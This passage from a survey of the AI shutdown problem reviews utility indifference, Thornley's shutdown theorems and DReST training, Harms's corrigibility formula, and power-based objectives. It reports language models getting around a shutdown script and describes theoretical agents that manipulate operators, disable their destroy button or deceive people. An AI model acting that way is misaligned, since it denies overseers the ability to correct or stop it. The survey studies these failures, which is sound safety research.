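Carey and Everitt also tested earlier designs against their definition. They found that utility indifference returns a weakly shutdown instructable policy under four assumptions. The main one, which they call a bridging assumption, is that the human remains vigilant if the agent pursues its normal reward as though nobody will ask for shutdown. The agent must also be able to obey whatever it did first, which fails if it has built unstoppable machinery. Finally, both requests must always be possible, and every policy must be cautious.

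Causal indifference, Taylor's version with interventions, does better. The agent prepares for both requests, so it is fully shutdown instructable if some obedient policy exists. But this proof, too, needs the bridging assumption.

In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, the agent earns more normal reward if it manipulates the operator. The operator may then fail to ask for shutdown when they want it, and can lose 4 units of utility as a result. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the operator and then obey whatever request they receive. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than having the agent off. Indifference removes the incentive to influence the request, but the agent can still influence it as a side effect of seeking normal reward.

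They examined a third design, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which the agent maximises the human's utility without knowing it in advance and learns about it from the human's behaviour. In their example, the human prefers one of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and reports which. Manipulation shifts the report by one, so that 2 becomes 0. An agent that is fairly sure manipulation has this effect can manipulate the human and undo the shift, for an expected utility above 2/3. If the agent is wrong, and this human reports accurately whatever it does, the expected utility is −2/3. An agent that does as told without manipulating the human gets 2/3 in either case.

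Carey and Everitt conclude that none of the earlier proposals produces fully shutdown instructable agents. Their own algorithm maximises a reward function *R* subject to obedience, vigilance and caution, and relies on *R* to exclude the idle agent. If *R* is the time spent in conversation, the algorithm picks the intended chatbot from the table, because that chatbot runs half the time and the other two candidates never run.

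Vigilance and caution are difficult to apply because they refer to the human's true utility. A designer who knew that utility could build an agent to maximise it, and would hardly need instructions. Carey and Everitt hope that other methods can approximate the constraints, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or using penalties like attainable utility preservation to make shutdown harmless. Obedience does not depend on values, but somebody has to define shutdown. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and it achieves nothing if the system has passed its work to other agents.

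### Usefulness as part of the problem

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley made usefulness part of the shutdown problem, which he described as designing agents that shut down when somebody presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. The last requirement excludes agents that are always off. The 2015 desiderata included a stronger requirement, that the agent otherwise maximise its normal utility.

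Thornley then proved three theorems which suggest that usefulness makes the other two requirements hard to meet. The first concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists the theorem's assumptions, which include that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by looking ahead, and does not care for its own sake whether it has tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, if the agent even slightly prefers what happens without a press, it tries to prevent one, and if it prefers what happens after a press, it tries to cause one. Soares and colleagues had proved a similar result for agents with utility functions, but Thornley's theorem does not require the agent to have one.

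The second theorem shows that agents able to distinguish finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference. The third shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later. An agent that cares about nothing is therefore easy to keep shutdownable, but the task gets harder as agents gain the discernment and patience that make them useful.

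### Agents that seek shutdown

One way to make an agent accept shutdown is to penalize it for running. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent from earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter whose reward is negative at every step until it shuts down and 0 afterwards. If the reward is −1 per step, running for ten steps scores −10 and shutting down immediately scores 0. This "suicidal" agent meets the criterion because it does not resist shutdown, but it is useless because it shuts down immediately.

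The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed building on this agent by designing AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get useful work from such a system by controlling its shutdown and granting it in return for completing a task. Goldstein and Robinson also value the design as a tripwire, because a system that became able to escape human control would use that ability to shut itself down, which would reveal the ability to its developers.

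This drops Thornley's requirement that an agent not try to get its shutdown button pressed. Soares and colleagues had pointed out the danger that an agent which cannot reach its button may do damage until somebody presses it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this danger. Carey and Everitt's definition would exclude an agent that does such damage, because switching it off afterwards leaves the human's utility below 0, so the agent is not cautious. But an agent that only makes a convincing threat might satisfy the definition if the threat itself harms nobody. Thorstad drops Thornley's requirement for a different reason, which is that one would want an agent to encourage people to shut it down if its actions would lead to a catastrophe.

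In 2025 Aran Nayebi proposed giving an agent several ranked objectives instead of a single one. Deference to people comes first, followed by preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, keeping its impact low, and finally its task. The objectives' weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proved bounds on how often such an agent violates the safety objectives, even if it learned them imperfectly.

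In this ranking, usefulness comes last. If every useful action has slightly more impact than doing nothing, and the agent counts even the slightest difference, the task never affects its choice and the agent does nothing, as it would under a flat penalty. The designer therefore has to decide which impacts are small enough to count as ties. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also lists effective pursuit of objectives as one of the requirements for shutdown, next to safe switching off and not tampering with the mechanism. (Non-Archimedean utilities are scales on which no amount of one good adds up to any amount of another, which amounts to a ranking.)

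*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines usefulness by comparison, seeking goals that do not lead an agent to avoid updates or shutdown but are competitive with goals that do. According to the paper's lay summary, the method starts from an ordinary goal and replaces the training signal with a measure of how well each action would have served that goal if the agent had rejected updates. The 2015 correction term similarly valued the first action as if nobody would press the button. In tests on navigation puzzles and on language models that write code, systems with the transformed goal accepted shutdown and still performed well when no update came. This standard is harder to meet by idling than a requirement that value exceed 0, because an idle agent would have to match one that works.

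### No preference between a long life and a short one

Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference about how long they run. The agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions until shutdown. Thornley calls this condition POST. For example, the agent would rather collect two coins in five steps than one coin in five steps, but it has no preference between any five-step trajectory and any two-step trajectory.

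The agent's lack of preference between lives of different lengths cannot be ordinary indifference. Suppose the agent were indifferent between a short life with one coin and a long life with two. It prefers a short life with two coins to a short life with one, so if its preferences are transitive, it also prefers the short life with two coins to the long life. It would then care about length. Under POST, the agent lacks a preference in both comparisons, so adding a coin to the short life does not make the agent prefer it to the long one. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* explains that the preferences among lives of equal length are meant to make the agent useful, and the missing preferences are meant to keep it from spending resources on lengthening or shortening its life.

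Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents with the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), which gives an agent less reward each time it repeats a game length. In a simplified version, the agent plays the same game twice and gets 1 for collecting all the coins available in the time it has chosen, or 0.9 if it chooses the same length again. An agent that collects all the available coins gets 1.9 in total if it always chooses the long game. If it chooses between the two lengths at random with equal probability, it averages 1.95, because it gets 2 when the lengths differ and 1.9 when they match.

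The games take place in gridworlds, where the agent moves from square to square and collects coins. If it steps on a special button, the game lasts longer. The experimenters score two properties separately. Neutrality measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the possible lengths *l*:

$$\text{Neutrality}(\pi)=-\sum_{l}P(l\mid\pi)\log_2P(l\mid\pi).$$

With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90:10 split and 0 for a policy that always chooses the same length. Usefulness measures how many coins *C* the agent collects compared with the best policy $\pi_l^*$ for the same length:

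$$\text{Usefulness}(\pi)=\sum_{l}P(l\mid\pi)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[C\mid l]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_l^*}[C\mid l]}.$$

Suppose an agent can reach one coin in a game of two steps and both coins in a game of five.

| Policy | Usefulness | Neutrality | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always long, takes both coins | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Always short, takes one coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin for the length, takes all it can | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
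| Tosses a coin for the length, takes nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent in the last row is useless but meets the neutrality condition, and the usefulness score excludes it. An agent that always stops as early as it can would pass if usefulness were the only condition.

In the first experiments, DReST agents learned to be both useful and neutral. In the 2025 journal version, Thornley and colleagues called this "some initial evidence" that the reward could work for advanced agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiments to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks choose the actions, and to language models.

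*Towards shutdownable agents*, a summary posted online, reports that agents trained with DReST scored 11 per cent higher on usefulness than agents with a conventional reward under one learning algorithm (PPO) and 18 per cent higher under another (A2C). The language models came close to the maximum score. The experimenters then put the language models in an unfamiliar situation where the models could pay to influence when shutdown would happen. Training roughly halved Qwen's average probability of doing so, which fell from 0.62 to 0.30, while Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on 59 per cent of prompts for Qwen and 53 per cent for Llama. After training, it was the most likely choice on 1 per cent of prompts for Qwen and none for Llama.

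The trained models hardly ever favoured interference, but they choose at random, and Qwen still interfered about three times in ten, which is far too often for an operator who needs to be sure the off switch will work.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad argues that designs like this sacrifice too much performance. In the table above, the neutral agent collects 1.5 coins on average, although it could get 2 by always pressing the button. Thorstad compares it to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he is jailed for it, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. The neutral agent does as well as possible for each game length but ignores that it could choose the length. If a longer game offered a hundred coins, the agent would still decide by coin toss whether to press the button, and would lose almost half of them on average.

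The loss can be arbitrarily large in absolute terms, as Thorstad says, but it is limited as a share of what was attainable. A neutral agent chooses each of *k* lengths equally often and does its best in each, so it gets at least 1/*k* of the maximum. It never loses more than half with two lengths, but it can lose nearly nine tenths with ten.

The usefulness score compares an agent only with others that live equally long, so an advantage of 11 or 18 per cent does not show that the agents collected more coins in total. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that Cullen and colleagues are aware of the problem and regard expected coins as closer to the ordinary meaning of "useful". The agent in the third row is a useless satisfier only to a degree, but the formal usefulness condition does not measure what it gives up.

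A defender of the proposal can answer that the gridworld exaggerates the loss, because the agent there can freely choose how long it runs, whereas operators would normally decide when to shut down a deployed system. A neutral agent would then collect as many coins as any other agent could in the time it gets. It would forgo only the coins it could have gained by resisting shutdown, as intended. This answer is less convincing when staying operational is part of the job. A delivery robot has to recharge, but if letting its battery run down counts as a shorter trajectory, a neutral robot has no reason to plug itself in.

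Whether such training is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it, and Thorstad thinks that the case for worrying about this is incomplete. He discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models mathematics problems and announced partway through that the next step would run a script to shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the script in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt said that this instruction took priority over every other. A team at DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once the prompt also explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that the experiment is not strong evidence that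 models resist shutdown when the request and its reasons are clear. He adds that no model in these tests was about to cause serious harm, so the results are limited evidence for or against the risk of catastrophe.

Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has said anything to. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds in the street, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that receives an urgent request to shut down learns that its plans may be about to go badly wrong, and if it cares about the outcome, it may prefer to be off. This is the reasoning behind CIRL, and it makes the agent's compliance depend on how it interprets the request. In Carey and Everitt's three-option example, the agent cares about exactly the right thing but misjudges how the human's reports work, and leaves the human worse off than if it had been shut down.

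## Measures of human power and the agents that raise them by doing harm, 2024 to 2026

An agent that is always off can meet many definitions of good shutdown behaviour, because they mostly list what an agent must not do. Some researchers have instead proposed that a good assistant increases the power of its principal, the person it works for. Power here means the ability to get what one wants by acting, whatever one happens to want. An idle assistant adds no power, so it scores lower than any assistant that helps. The designer doesn't need to know what the principal wants. An assistant that ignored orders or resisted correction would seem to reduce the principal's power, so this one measure might cover both usefulness and safety.

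In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a strategy called Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST) on this idea. The 2015 work on corrigibility had tried to combine a normal goal with a willingness to shut down. Harms thinks this was a mistake because almost any goal besides corrigibility gives an agent reasons to resist correction, so corrigibility is a CAST agent's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes the strategy for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems. Such a model's overriding objective would be to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it.

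### Power as the effect of a person's choices

Harms measures how far the world responds to what somebody does. In his example, Queen Alice orders dinner from her servants. She values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. The servants bring what she ordered 70 per cent of the time and each of the other foods 15 per cent of the time, so her dinner has an expected value of 44.5. If somebody with random tastes had placed the order, all three foods would be equally likely, with an average value to Alice of 13.3. The difference, about 31, is her power over her diet. It would be about 57 if the servants never made mistakes.

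Suppose the servants read Alice's body language instead and bring her favourite food whatever she orders. She eats well, but Harms wanted this to count as having no power, because her orders have no effect. He therefore calculates the first value as if the order were a mistake. The order expresses one set of values, *v*, but the person giving it really holds another, *v*′. The result is then judged by *v*:

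$$\text{power}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{v,v'\sim Q}\Big[v\big(d(x,v',a_v)\big)-v\big(d(x,v',a_{v'})\big)\Big].$$

Here *x* is the environment, including the assistant, $a_v$ is the action that somebody with values *v* would take, and $d(x,v',a)$ is what happens if a person with values *v*′ takes action *a*. The average also covers any randomness in actions and results. Servants who read body language serve the favourite food of a person with values *v*′ in both terms, so the difference is 0. An assistant that makes everyone order pizza because pizza is easy to provide also leaves the principal with zero power, since the order no longer depends on values.

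*Q* is a fixed distribution that gives simpler values more weight. Harms used it instead of the principal's probable values, because an assistant scored on those could raise its score by making people's values more random.

An assistant's policy π gets the score

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi)=\big[\text{power under }\pi-\text{power under }\pi_0\big]\times\text{sim}(\pi,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing. The factor sim lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the principal's values under π move away from what they would have been under $\pi_0$. Without it, the assistant could brainwash people whenever this would make them more powerful. The bracket is 0 for the idle policy, so any policy that increases power without completely replacing the principal's values scores higher.

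The measure of harm considered here seems crude. It penalises an assistant for teaching its principal the history of philosophy. It also penalises the assistant for protecting the principal from manipulation by others, because an idle assistant would have let the manipulation succeed.

### An assistant that waits to be told to stop

Harms applied the measure to the three-step shutdown problem from 2015. Even if the assistant knows that its principal almost certainly wants it off, it doesn't shut down at the first step, because it could then no longer respond to other orders, and *Q* gives weight to the values behind those orders however unlikely they are. Instead, it prepares to carry out whatever the principal may ask for and helps the principal express it. If the principal presses the button, the assistant shuts down, because this makes the principal's action effective. An agent that is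 always off does badly on the measure because it responds to every order in the same way.

This version leaves out the useful work an agent should do before anyone tells it to stop. Harms extended the measure to a series of orders by averaging over time, but an early order to make paperclips then counts as much as a later order to stop making them. The agent might also refuse to shut down, because its principal might want something from it later. Harms suggested giving most of the weight to the present, but did not specify the details.

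### How the formula rewards ruin

In late 2025, Harms reported that the formula gives an agent an incentive to ruin the universe. He found the problem while working on a toy example at the request of a commenter called Towards_Keeperhood.

To derive the incentive, assume that people's orders reveal exactly the values they express, and that the assistant knows its principal's real values and can bring about any outcome. The assistant is then a function $f(v',v)$ that takes the real values and the values expressed in the order, and returns an outcome. The formula becomes

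$$\text{power}=\mathbb{E}_{v,v'\sim Q}\big[v(f(v',v))-v(f(v',v'))\big].$$

Suppose a mayor has a plot of land that can become a garden or a library. Under *Q*, the mayor is equally likely to be a gardener, who values a garden at 10 and a library at 0, or a reader, who has the opposite values. An obedient assistant builds whichever one the mayor orders. It scores 5, the highest possible with these two outcomes, so the measure seems to work.

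The example can also include a third outcome, a poisoned wasteland, which scores −90 under both values. A second assistant checks whether the order matches the mayor's real values. It obeys if the order doesn't match and creates the wasteland if it does.

| Values in the order, *v* | Real values, *v*′ | Obedient assistant | Assistant that punishes sincere orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener | Gardener | 10 − 10 = 0 | −90 − (−90) = 0 |
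| Gardener | Reader | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − (−90) = 100 |
| Reader | Gardener | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − (−90) = 100 |
| Reader | Reader | 10 − 10 = 0 | −90 − (−90) = 0 |
| Average | | 5 | 50 |

The wasteland doesn't lower the second assistant's score in the first and last rows, because it appears in both terms and cancels. In the middle rows it appears only in the subtracted term, so a worse outcome raises the score. The assistant obeys only when people order something they don't want. Because real people usually order what they want, a real mayor who wants a garden and asks for one gets the wasteland.

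Harms expects a powerful agent of this kind to make itself impossible to correct and then turn as much of the universe as it can into whatever is terrible according to most possible values, which might include torturing people. The agent is an extreme case of a harmful agent that satisfies a formal definition, because it scores higher on a measure of corrigibility than an obedient agent does. Harms concluded that people should be extremely cautious about putting a minus sign in front of human values. Arbital's entry on utility indifference had given a similar warning years earlier. In 2024 Harms had noticed that the subtracted term might reward making outcomes worse, but he was unsure how much this mattered.

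Hiding the mayor's real values from the assistant doesn't solve the problem. An assistant that sees only the order scores highest by choosing the outcome with the largest gap between its value to the person who ordered it and its average value under *Q*. An ordinary garden has a gap of 10 − 5 = 5. Suppose the assistant could instead burn all the town's books and use the ash to fertilise the garden. The gardener would rate this outcome at 9 and the reader at −90. The average is −40.5, so the gap is 49.5, and the assistant makes the garden by burning the books.

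### Three attempts at a repair

Harms's simplest repair is to drop the subtracted term. The obedient assistant then scores 10 in the example, and the one that punishes sincere orders scores −40. But if an order is ambiguous, the assistant will tend to serve whatever values are most common under *Q*. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so it might accumulate power until the principal clarifies the order, which Harms doesn't consider corrigible.

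His second repair keeps the subtraction but draws a third set of values, *v*\*, for the person in the second term:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v(f(v',v))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[v(f(v^*,v'))\big].$$

The wasteland now scores 2.5 and obedience scores 5, so the assistant no longer gets a higher score by punishing sincere orders. Burning the books still scores 49.5 if the assistant treats a reader's order just as spitefully. Harms disliked this version because it is more complicated, keeps the minus sign and doesn't seem to capture what power means.

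A reviewer of the strategy suggested halving the subtracted term, and expected this to prevent the ruin but not the accumulation of resources. In the example, obedience then scores 7.5 and the wasteland 5. The repair fails if there are more possible sets of values. With ten equally likely sets, a different building might be worth 10 under each, with the other buildings worth 0 and the wasteland −90. Responding to a sincere order with the building worth 10 then contributes 10 − ½ × 10 = 5 to the total, while responding with the wasteland contributes −90 + ½ × 900 = 360.

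Harms recommended discarding the formalism except as a cautionary tale.

### Whether the formula matters for training

Harms warned in 2024 that the formula was certainly wrong in some ways and too hard to compute in realistic cases. He never wanted anyone to train a system on it. He preferred training on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour, because he trusts people to spot subtle failures in concrete situations more than he trusts an equation. Another reviewer of CAST saw no clear reason why a formalism should matter to how developers currently build AI. On this view, the error does little damage to the strategy.

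The 2015 paper answers this by arguing that, even if a system learns from examples, it helps to know exactly what it should learn. Somebody who knows that 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16 but has no general idea of addition will find it hard to choose good training examples or to test whether a system has learned to add. CAST has this difficulty with manipulation. A commenter asked how anyone could collect examples of assistants that don't manipulate people when nobody can say exactly what manipulation is. Harms proposed starting with uncontroversial cases in a few familiar tasks and training the system to be passive everywhere else.

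This may work for early systems, but the person choosing the examples still relies on some idea of power. Harms seriously tried to express his own idea in a formula, and nobody noticed its worst consequence for more than a year, although he says that few people had checked the mathematics. We can infer little from this error about what a model trained on good examples would do, but it shows how easily somebody can hold a plausible idea of power without seeing that acting on it would lead to a catastrophe.

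Harms still believes in the wider strategy. Corrigibility seems to him much simpler than human values, and he thinks developers who narrowly miss it have a better chance of recovering. But he became less optimistic about such near misses after conversations with Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher. He had thought developers could gradually move nearly corrigible agents towards full corrigibility. He now points out that two agents can behave almost equally well and still need completely different designs, so a small improvement in behaviour might require building a new agent.

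Gillen and John Wentworth also persuaded Harms that developers would soon run out of visible faults to correct. An engineer who fixes a grinding noise in an engine can run it to check the repair, but running a very powerful AI to check a fix could be an irreversible mistake. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms called the CAST agenda "extremely dangerous" and said that slowing down AI research would be much wiser, if it is possible.

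### Counting the goals a person can reach

One can also measure power without subtracting anybody's values. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals a person could achieve. A goal is a set of states that somebody might want to bring about, such as being in a particular room. For each possible goal *g*, a robot estimates the probability $V(g)$ that the person would reach it if they tried, allowing for their habits and mistakes. The person's power, in bits, is

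$$W=\log_2 X,\qquad X=\sum_g V(g)^{\zeta}.$$

With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has *X* = 2 and a power of 1 bit. A person who can choose only between two coin tosses, each with two possible results, has *X* = 4 × ¼ = 1 and a power of 0 bits. The robot therefore has a reason to make outcomes more reliable.

In the simplest version, the robot combines the power of several people by adding up −1/*X* for each person. If two people each have *X* = 2, the total is −½ − ½ = −1. Reducing one of them to *X* = 1 brings the total below −1 however powerful the other becomes. The robot will therefore never take away somebody's last choice between two options to empower somebody else who already has at least two.

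Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small gridworld in which a locked door stood between a person and their goal. The robot did not know the goal, and its objective contained no information about what the person wanted. In all five training runs, the robot still learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, which was clearly useful to the person. But the test involved only one person and no off switch, so it could not reveal most of the unwanted behaviour that they describe in theory.

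### A robot that disables its destroy button

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version of the measure partly from axioms and works out what a robot would do in several small models. Some of the results are attractive. If a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and discounts outcomes by 1 per cent for each step of delay, the robot asks for confirmation once before acting. This raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96, while asking a second time would lower it slightly. The robot also avoids offering so many options that people choose badly.

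In another model, the robot has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. Heitzig and Potham prove that the robot disables the destroy button for most values of the model's parameters. It usually leaves the pause button working, but disables that too if it expects people to use the buttons too often or if its help is too valuable.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a person can reach 16 goals with the robot's help and 2 without it. A working destroy button doubles the 16 to 32, because the person can combine each goal with keeping or destroying the robot. If the robot disables the button, it scores −1/16 at every step. If it leaves the button working, it scores −1/32 at every step until somebody presses the button and −1/2 at every step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot leaves the button working only if the chance of a press is below about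 0.07 per cent per step. This limit falls as the robot becomes more useful, to about 0.016 per cent if it can help the person reach 64 goals.

The robot may also deceive people about each other. Suppose two farmers share a well, and each will save water only if the other does. If each expects the other to waste it, the robot could increase their power by falsely telling each that the other has started saving. The robot might also become more powerful than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand.

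Heitzig and Potham report these possibilities and call for independent researchers to look for more. They suggest some repairs, such as penalising the robot when people's beliefs about each other differ from its model of their behaviour. They also suggest having the robot plan as if it might break down or turn against people at any time, so that people depend on it less.

But they also write that it is unclear whether the unwanted effects are really undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. This argument would excuse almost any harmful agent that satisfies a formal definition of safety, because such an agent always does well by that definition. One can defend a robot's refusal to be destroyed by arguing that people would regret losing it, but the defence has to rest on a reason like that and not on the robot's score. The robot also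 fails the obedience condition in Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown instructability.

### Helping one person at another's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to a bystander when an assistant tries to empower its user. It measures empowerment as the mutual information between a person's actions and the later state of the world, which is how much the actions reveal about what happens next. A person who is equally likely to make any of four moves, each leading to a different square, has 2 bits of empowerment. If boxes block every move, all four choices have the same result and the person has 0 bits.

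Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the bystander's empowerment, added up over time with later steps counting for less, when the assistant follows policy π. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

$$D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi)>0,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy. Yang and colleagues prove that this happens if the assistant takes actions that help the user and hurt the bystander often enough for the losses to outweigh any gains the bystander makes elsewhere. The theorem is close to bookkeeping, so the experiments matter more.

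The experimenters generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal that moved whenever they reached it. The experimenters trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. Neither assistant took the bystander's empowerment into account. The table shows how often each assistant disempowered the bystander.

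| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around and push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Walk around, push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal or blocked a narrow passage. In the last condition, the goal-inferring assistant often froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximizing assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it had less reason to stop them. The goal-inferring assistant had the highest rate of harm, but empowering the user still hurt the bystander in more than a quarter of the layouts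 in every condition.

These rates depend on the reference policy, which in the experiments was an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is. A random assistant would sometimes move the box, so leaving it counts as disempowerment. Compared with an assistant that does nothing, the bystander might lose no power. Impact penalties had the same problem, since their results also depended on the choice of baseline. The experimenters also built these layouts with boxes placed around the user, so the rates do not estimate how often real assistants would harm bystanders.

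The obvious fix is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts. In 106 of them, the assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and did not change it significantly in the rest. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander reached more goals and the user reached fewer.

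Somebody has to decide how much the user should give up, and weighting everyone equally is only one option. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to people with less power, which would protect a trapped bystander. But an assistant that follows it might spend most of its time helping strangers, so few people would buy it.

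## Searching for unwanted satisfiers by machine, up to 2026

Researchers have found most degenerate satisfiers by thinking hard about a definition, and Harms needed more than a year to see what his formula rewards. Hardware engineers have used programs to search for one fault of this kind since the 1990s. More recently, AI systems that write mathematical proofs have found many others, often while working on something else.

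### Vacuity checking

A chip design has finitely many states, so a program called a model checker can go through all of them and establish whether the design meets a specification. Engineers write specifications in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, use this example:

$$AG(\text{req}\rightarrow AF\,\text{grant}).$$

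*AG* means "at every point of every possible run" and *AF* means "sooner or later, however the run continues", so the formula requires that every request eventually get a grant. A design satisfies this formula if none of its components ever sends a request. The model checker then reports success, and the engineer doesn't learn that half of the formula had no effect on the result.

In 1997 Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, described an automatic test for vacuous passes. A specification passes vacuously if some part of it makes no difference to the result. To test the part about grants, the program replaces it with "false", which no design can meet, and runs the check again. The altered formula, *AG*(req → false), means that nobody ever sends a request. If the design meets this too, the first pass was vacuous. Otherwise, the model checker returns a run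 that contains a request. Since the design met the original specification, that request is granted, and the run gives the engineer an example of the design meeting the specification non-vacuously. The literature calls such a run an interesting witness.

The IBM team reported that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's surroundings.

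The same check works on the criterion "the vase never breaks while the robot's wheels are turning". Replacing "the vase doesn't break" with "false" gives "the wheels never turn". The robot that stays on its charger also satisfies this altered formula, so the check flags it. The robot that nudges the vase off the shelf and then brakes turns its wheels, so it fails the altered formula and the check does not flag it. Vacuity checking is good at finding useless satisfiers but easily misses harmful ones.

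The check can also raise a false alarm. It separates a chatbot that is always off from the intended chatbot on Carey and Everitt's obedience condition, because when the request is changed from "shut down" to "stay on", the always-off chatbot still meets the condition and the intended one doesn't. But it flags both chatbots on their vigilance condition, which applies only where the user should expect to be better off with the agent off. That situation never arises with the always-off chatbot. It never arises with the intended chatbot either, because the user asks for shutdown in every bad case and the chatbot obeys.

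Engineers have the same trouble. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that the people who run these checks do not regard every vacuity as a problem, a much weaker claim than the IBM team's that vacuity "always" indicates one. Ben-David and Kupferman report in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users value some results highly and find others meaningless.

One can also run the check on a specification alone, before any design exists. According to *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, a specification passes vacuously in every system exactly when one can simplify it without changing its meaning. "The vase breaks at most once" is an extreme case, because it simplifies to "true".

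### Erdős problem 124

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which mathematicians write statements and proofs in a formal language. Its kernel, a small trusted component, checks that each proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement expresses what the mathematician meant. In the comparison with AI safety, the formal statement corresponds to the safety criterion, and a proof that Lean accepts corresponds to an agent that satisfies the criterion.

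*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example that closely resembles the missing requests. A combinatorics problem concerned the smallest period of a sequence, which is the smallest positive shift that leaves it unchanged. The Lean version required that no number below *N* be a period. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and shifting by 0 leaves every sequence unchanged, so no positive *N* meets the requirement. Any theorem that assumes such an *N* is therefore true, whatever its conclusion.

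In the best-documented case, the fault arose at an earlier stage. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. Problem 124 starts from several whole numbers *d* of at least 3, called bases, whose fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to 1 or more. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of distinct powers of the bases. In one version the powers include $d^0=1$, so each base contributes a 1. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover built by the company Harmonic, proved this version in Lean.

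The proof is short. With bases 3, 4 and 7, the powers in order of size are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Brown's criterion, a known result, guarantees that one can make every positive whole number from a list that starts with 1, using each entry at most once, if no entry exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1. Let *a* be any power on the list above 1. The powers of a base *d* that are smaller than *a* add up to at least (*a* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Over all the bases, the smaller powers therefore add up to at least

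$$\sum_i\frac{a-1}{d_i-1}\ge a-1,$$

which is what the criterion requires. For instance, the entries before 27 add up to 42.

The harder version, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, leaves out the 1s. The list then begins 3, 4, 7, 9. You can't make 5 or 6 from these numbers, and the argument fails at the first entry, so Aristotle's proof doesn't settle this version.

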